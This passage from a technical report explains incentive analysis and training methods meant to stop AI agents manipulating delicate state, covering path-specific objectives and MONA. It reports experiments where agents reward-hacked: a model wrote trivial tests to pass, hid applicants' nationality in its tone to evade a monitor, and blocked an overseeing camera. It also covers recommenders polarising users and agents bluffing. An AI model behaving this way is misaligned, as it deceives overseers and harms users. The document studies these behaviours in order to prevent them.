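All four versions hold the other decision rules fixed while X responds to a different decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues question this assumption because policies often change when the environment does. For example, an adversary who learns that an agent has more information may act more cautiously, so the extra information can leave the agent worse off.

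Their example of control incentives is the actor-critic architecture, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward. Its two components learn together. The critic scores every possible action, and the actor chooses one. The actor's utility is the score of its action, while the critic does better when its scores predict the actual reward more closely. The action affects the state of the environment, which in turn affects the reward.

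The actor receives the critic's score rather than the reward, so no directed path leads from its action through the state to its utility. Under the single-decision definition, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet it chooses actions as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward.

A recommender with O = D and 5 + k·O − D clicks shows how that happens. Once the critic has seen the results of both kinds of post, it scores neutral posts at 5 and polarising ones at 4 + k. With k = 4, the actor polarises but has no incentive on the user's opinion, like the component of a Q-learning system that picks the highest estimate. Now suppose that opinions stop affecting clicks, so that k falls to 0:

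| When k falls to 0 | Score for polarising posts | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| After both components have finished learning | 8 | polarising |
| Before they learn, but with the critic's old scores held fixed | 8 | polarising |
| Before they learn, with both free to adapt | 4 | neutral |

The actor responds to the change only if the critic does. An analysis that holds the critic's scores fixed removes the connection that makes the actor's behaviour depend on the user's opinion.

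Carey notes that the critic could be drawn as a second agent, with a Q-learner's estimates as its decision and prediction error as its loss. This doesn't repair the analysis, because the same variables would still satisfy the path condition.

Treating the two policies as one decision does not help either. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that this method works only for a single agent, and the actor and the critic have different utilities. If one agent chose both policies to maximise the actor's utility, it would give some action the highest possible score and then take that action, whatever the user clicked on.

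### When the other policies can stay fixed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents this kind of adaptation by pairing each variable with a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second changes in response to the first.

They also distinguish between interventions before and after agents choose their policies. Agents can adapt only to pre-policy interventions. In a system that learns by repetition, a pre-policy intervention applies in every round, while a post-policy intervention changes a single round after learning has finished.

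In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. It slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose somebody lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that knows about the change goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. One that doesn't know keeps going right, and its success rate falls to 30%.

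According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Discovering Agents* suggests that the single-decision criterion is appropriate when no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention. In the mouse example, we test for an incentive on position by letting the position respond as if the mouse had gone left, which lowers the mouse's chance of getting the cheese from 0.7 to 0.3. Neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese adapts to that change, so the criterion is appropriate here.

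The two-post recommender meets the condition if it sees the user's opinion before it picks the second post and responds optimally to every opinion. Its second rule is then to show polarising posts to polarised users and neutral posts to moderate ones. Changing how the first post affects her opinion may change which post comes second, but it doesn't change the rule. We can therefore hold the rule fixed, and the total falls from 12 to 9 if her opinion alone stays moderate. If the recommender can't see her opinion, the best second post depends on how the first one affected her. The second rule then changes with that effect, which is why holding it fixed gave 8 instead of 9.

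The actor-critic fails the condition because the critic's rule adapts. Kenton and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include optimal play in every decision context, that a diagram shows which mechanisms a decision rule can respond to. Roughly, these are the mechanisms that would still tell us something about the agent's utility once we knew its decision and everything it observed. By this test, the actor's rule does not respond directly to the mechanism for the user's opinion, but it responds to the critic's rule, which does. A change in how opinions form can therefore affect the actor's rule through the critic's.

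Kenton and colleagues also test whether an agent values a variable only as a means. If the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so its position matters to it only because of the cheese. The actor-critic recommender behaves similarly when both components can relearn. With k = 4, the actor switches to neutral posts if polarising ones stop changing opinions. If opinions have no effect on clicks, it shows neutral posts whether or not polarising ones change opinions. The actor behaves as though the user's opinion were a means to clicks, although its own utility doesn't depend on that opinion when the critic's scores are fixed.

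There is still no general definition of instrumental control incentives for several adapting agents. Carey leaves it to future work and expects the single-agent path condition both to allow incentives that don't exist and to miss some that do. It could allow too many because assuming that other agents play their best responses limits what they can do. It could miss some because agents that observe and respond to one another's policies can create routes of influence that the original diagram doesn't show.

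Whether other policies adapt can also depend on whether we analyse training or the finished system. A thermostat won't adjust if its heater starts cooling the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because a trained policy is usually frozen, whereas the training process adapts. If the actor and critic are both frozen after training, the single-decision analysis correctly implies that the actor will keep polarising users even if their opinions stop affecting clicks. To predict what the actor would learn under a different click function, we have to let the critic learn too.

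## Training an agent without the incentive

The recommender with the click function 5 + 4·O − D polarises its users because it gains four clicks through their opinions and loses only one directly. Its designers could add a penalty for polarised opinions, but they would have to decide which opinions users should hold. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the path-specific objective in 2022, which scores an action by its effect on utility along every causal path except those that pass through variables the designers have marked as delicate. An agent that maximises this score gains nothing by influencing those variables.

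### Delicate state

A part of the environment is delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. For example, a person's political beliefs may be both.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons a reward might be hard to specify. There may be no acceptable ranking of the variable's possible values, or people may not trust the designers to write one. If the variable is the mechanism that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also disable the punishment for altering it. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading system would profit from deliberately moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

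Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to control it. The recommender polarises users even though it is rewarded only for clicks.

The agent may still change the delicate state by accident, so the method is safe only if that state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions.

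### Scoring an action against a baseline

With one decision and one delicate variable X, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a baseline decision b.
2. Compute X_b, the value X would take under the baseline, with all random inputs unchanged.
3. For each available decision d, compute utility with the decision set to d and X set to X_b.
4. Train the agent to choose the decision with the highest average score.

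In a decision context c, the score is

score(d) = E[U_{d,X_b} | c]

Strictly, the objective is the path-specific effect U_{d,X_b} − U_b, but subtracting U_b doesn't change which decision is best because U_b is the same for every d.

In the original recommender, let the baseline be neutral posts, so that the opinion used in every score is O_0 = 0:

score(neutral) = 5 + 4·0 − 0 = 5

score(polarising) = 5 + 4·0 − 1 = 4

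The recommender now shows neutral posts, and the user stays moderate. If we subtract U_0 = 5, polarising posts score −1, which is their natural direct effect.

For the user who slightly prefers polarising posts, whose click function is 5 + 4·O + D, neutral posts score 5 and polarising posts score 6. So the recommender still polarises her as a side effect, as it does under the predicted-clicks redesign. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger when the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising.

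For longer problems, the designers divide the state of the environment at each step into a robust part S, which the agent may use as it likes, and a delicate part Z. To score an action, they fix the policy the agent will follow afterwards and work out how Z would develop from then on under the baseline. The score is the total utility if the agent takes the action and then follows that policy, while Z develops as it would under the baseline.

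### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting objective allows no instrumental control incentive on Z. An agent that maximises the score behaves optimally in a modified diagram without the arrows from actions and from S to later values of Z. The arrows from S must also be removed because an action could otherwise reach Z through S. For example, posts might lead a user to join a group, and the group might then change her opinion. Without either set of arrows, no directed path leads from the action through Z to utility, so the path condition rules out an incentive.

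With a single decision, we can also see this from the score. The score depends on X_b rather than the actual X, and X_b is the same whatever the agent decides. So if X alone responded to a different decision, the score would not change.

Farquhar and colleagues also say that the trained agent does not intend to affect the delicate state. Deleting the path rules out that intention too, by Ward and colleagues' theorem.

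The theorem is about the score, but actual clicks still depend on the user's opinion. A recommender that shows neutral posts gets 5 clicks, and would get 9 if the user's opinion became polarised and nothing else changed. If training produced a system that pursued clicks instead of the score, the theorem would not apply to it.

### Choosing the baseline

The incentive disappears under any baseline, but the baseline can affect which posts the recommender shows. The table gives the scores of four click functions under two baselines.

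| Clicks (with O = D) | Neutral baseline: neutral / polarising posts | Polarising baseline: neutral / polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4·O − D | 5 / 4 | 9 / 8 |
| 5 + 4·O + D | 5 / 6 | 9 / 10 |
| 5 + 3·D·O | 5 / 5 | 5 / 8 |
| 5 + 3·max(D, O) | 5 / 8 | 8 / 8 |

In the first two rows, a polarised opinion adds four clicks to both options, so the baseline doesn't matter. With 5 + 3·D·O, a neutral baseline leaves the recommender indifferent, while a polarising baseline makes it polarise. Designers could end up with a polarising baseline by treating their platform's current behaviour as normal.

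According to Farquhar and colleagues, the most principled option is to simulate a trustworthy policy and use the delicate state it would produce. If designers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops. They can also hold the state fixed at its current value if they expect it to change little. The redesign that rewards a recommender for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions does this.

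Whatever the method, the baseline value must not depend on anything downstream of the action, because that would restore the incentive. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, or the standard guarantees that training converges will not apply.

In problems with more than one step, experiments generally can't determine the path-specific effect. The robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, since it affects both the later delicate state and utility. Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can compute the effect in a simulation, and that even a rough estimate removes the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. But a wrong estimate can produce the wrong behaviour. With 5 + 3·D·O, for instance, the recommender would polarise a user if the designers mistakenly believed she would be polarised under the baseline.

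### Earlier proposals of the same kind

Several earlier proposals are special cases of this method. One is *decoupled approval* (Uesato and colleagues, 2020), in which the agent takes one action but receives feedback on another drawn from the same policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues also count the counterfactual oracle, whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads, among the methods that remove the incentive.

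Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to value from human feedback while already acting on what they have learned. Such an agent may gain by influencing the feedback. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 for making tea if its owner wants tea, and 3 for making coffee if she wants coffee. She wants tea, but the robot can persuade her to want coffee, with a penalty of 0.5 for doing so. It would then get 2.5 instead of 1.

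Persuading its owner lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 under either of the reward functions it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can still prefer such a policy when it can push the learning process towards a more generous reward function. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. The robot's learning process would be uninfluenceable if the reward function depended on what its owner would have wanted had the robot said nothing. Persuading her would then give the robot a reward of only 0.5, so it would make tea.

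### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a small artificial environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push him into the river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the objective holds it at its current value when scoring possible futures.

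An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, this plan scores nothing, because the score is calculated as if the person were still standing on the path. An agent with this objective therefore takes the long way.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward after subtracting 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
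| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column includes a penalty that represents what the designers really care about. The path-specific agents never received that penalty in training. The third agent sometimes barges by accident, and the difference between its two averages suggests that this happens in about one run in twenty. It then takes the short way, because the person is no longer blocking it. The experiment is easy to follow, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for barging would have worked as well.

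Their second experiment used a simulated content platform that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to predict what users will click on, and every ten steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. Users who click on articles return more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service.

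They applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy, and ran each version 100 times for 2,000 steps. One version kept users' preferences at their starting values. Another used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a third assumed that each user would like her favourite topic slightly more at every step.

Preferences drifted less under all three versions than under ordinary training, and the simulated random policy did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The researchers also tested a remedy from the 2020 study, moving the networks between groups of users. It slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

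Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. Users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, so accurate recommendations change their preferences faster whatever the recommender's incentives. The delicate state is therefore not stable. Farquhar and colleagues use this result to warn that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety. They add that stability is hard to prove, and that earlier proposals of the same kind also implicitly depend on it.

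### Indifference instead of protection

An agent trained this way doesn't try to keep the delicate state constant or to avoid changing it. Two additions to the ice-cream example, made for this report, illustrate this.

Suppose that a gust of wind is about to blow the person into the river, and that the agent can hold on to him, which lowers its score by 0.5. An agent that loses 20 whenever his position changes will hold on and then take the long way, for a total of 0.5. The path-specific agent won't hold on, because its score treats him as standing on the path even if he is blown into the river, and holding on would reduce that score from 1 to 0.5. This indifference is desirable when the delicate state is a user's politics, but much less desirable here, where it means the agent lets the person fall into the river.

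Now suppose there is no wind, but a third route gives a utility of 2 and happens to knock the person into the river. A penalty above 1 on the agent's own impact would make it avoid that route. The path-specific agent takes the route, since 2 is more than 1 wherever the person is standing. If such routes are common, the person's position isn't stable, and designers also need an impact penalty or a rule against knocking people over.

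### What the designers have to decide

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers need a causal diagram and that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. If they divide it badly, the method can fail. In the earlier model with opinions on taxes (T) and immigration (M), the click function was 5 + 3·max(T, M), and polarising posts changed both opinions. If the designers mark only opinions on taxes as delicate and choose a neutral baseline, polarising posts still score 8 against 5 for neutral ones, because the recommender can gain the same clicks by changing opinions on immigration. If they mark both opinions as delicate, both kinds of post score 5.

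Designers also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it consists of someone's beliefs. Deciding what to mark as delicate is an ethical question outside the theorem's scope.

Marking too much as off limits makes the objective remove good influence along with bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this in two small games where one player sends a signal and the other responds. The researchers treated the second player's response as off limits during training.

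In the first game, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and attacks only if the player retreats. The player gets 2 for not being attacked, and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A player that always defends, and so bluffs when it is weak, averages 0.9·3 + 0.1·2 = 2.9, while an honest player averages 0.9·3 + 0.1·1 = 2.8. Ordinary training produced the bluffing policy, while training with the path-specific objective, which counted only the 1 for suitable behaviour, produced the honest policy.

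In the second game, the first player sees a number and sends a message about it, and the second player bets on the number. The first player gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The first player's utility depends entirely on the second player's bet, so the path-specific objective makes every message equally good and the first player learns nothing. The same would happen to the recommender if its clicks were 5 + 4·O.

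Sahbane and colleagues compared this with "shielding", in which a checker tests whether a policy is deceptive and, if so, keeps a known safe policy in place. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and their checker goes through every possible setting of the game, which may be impractical in larger problems. Both games are simple enough to solve without training, so the results are only a proof of concept.

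### Ignoring everything after the current step

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, with Farquhar again as first author, described a method that doesn't require designers to say which later variables are delicate. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards that actually follow.

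For example, the recommender that shows two posts in a row gets 12 clicks if both are polarising, because the first post changes the user's opinion and the second exploits that change. If each post counts only for its own clicks and the overseer adds nothing, a neutral first post is better, with 5 clicks against 4 for a polarising one. The user then stays moderate, so the same is true of the second post, and the total is 10 clicks.

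The method doesn't help with the original recommender, where the post changes the user's opinion before she clicks. Everything happens in one step, so polarising posts still score higher, 8 to 5. A path-specific objective can remove that incentive because it separates paths within a single step.

The theorem in *MONA* rules out an instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, but leaves one on the immediate reward and on the approval. It also lists the current state alongside those two. But in the paper's formulas the agent observes that state before it acts, so the path condition rules out an incentive on it, unless "current state" means the state just after the action.

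The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments, looking for multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward by an undesirable strategy that needs at least two steps. Both kinds used the same rewards, but in ordinary training, later rewards also influenced what the agent learned to do at earlier steps.

In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With *MONA*, it earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

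In another experiment, the same model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never caught it. The agent described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the *MONA* agent's performance didn't change. The *MONA* agent's score was about the highest possible without nationality.

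The monitor had less effect than expected. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid where an agent pushes blocks into a hole and a camera ends the game after the first block goes in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in both blocks. The agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one block, as intended. With less accurate approval, agents needed to optimise over more steps to perform well, though with some settings they still performed well without blocking the camera.

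Approval must not depend on what happens after the action, for the same reason that a baseline must not. To test this in the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because a path now led from its text through the frozen model's decision to its reward.

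Even when approval doesn't depend on outcomes, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It can also still cheat within a single step. In the programming environment, it could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers argue that overseers can usually detect such cheating more easily, as long as each step is small enough to evaluate.

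The method also excludes good strategies that no overseer would foresee. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An agent trained with *MONA* would be unlikely to find such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. The researchers recommended better monitoring for the systems of early 2025, and proposed their method for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.
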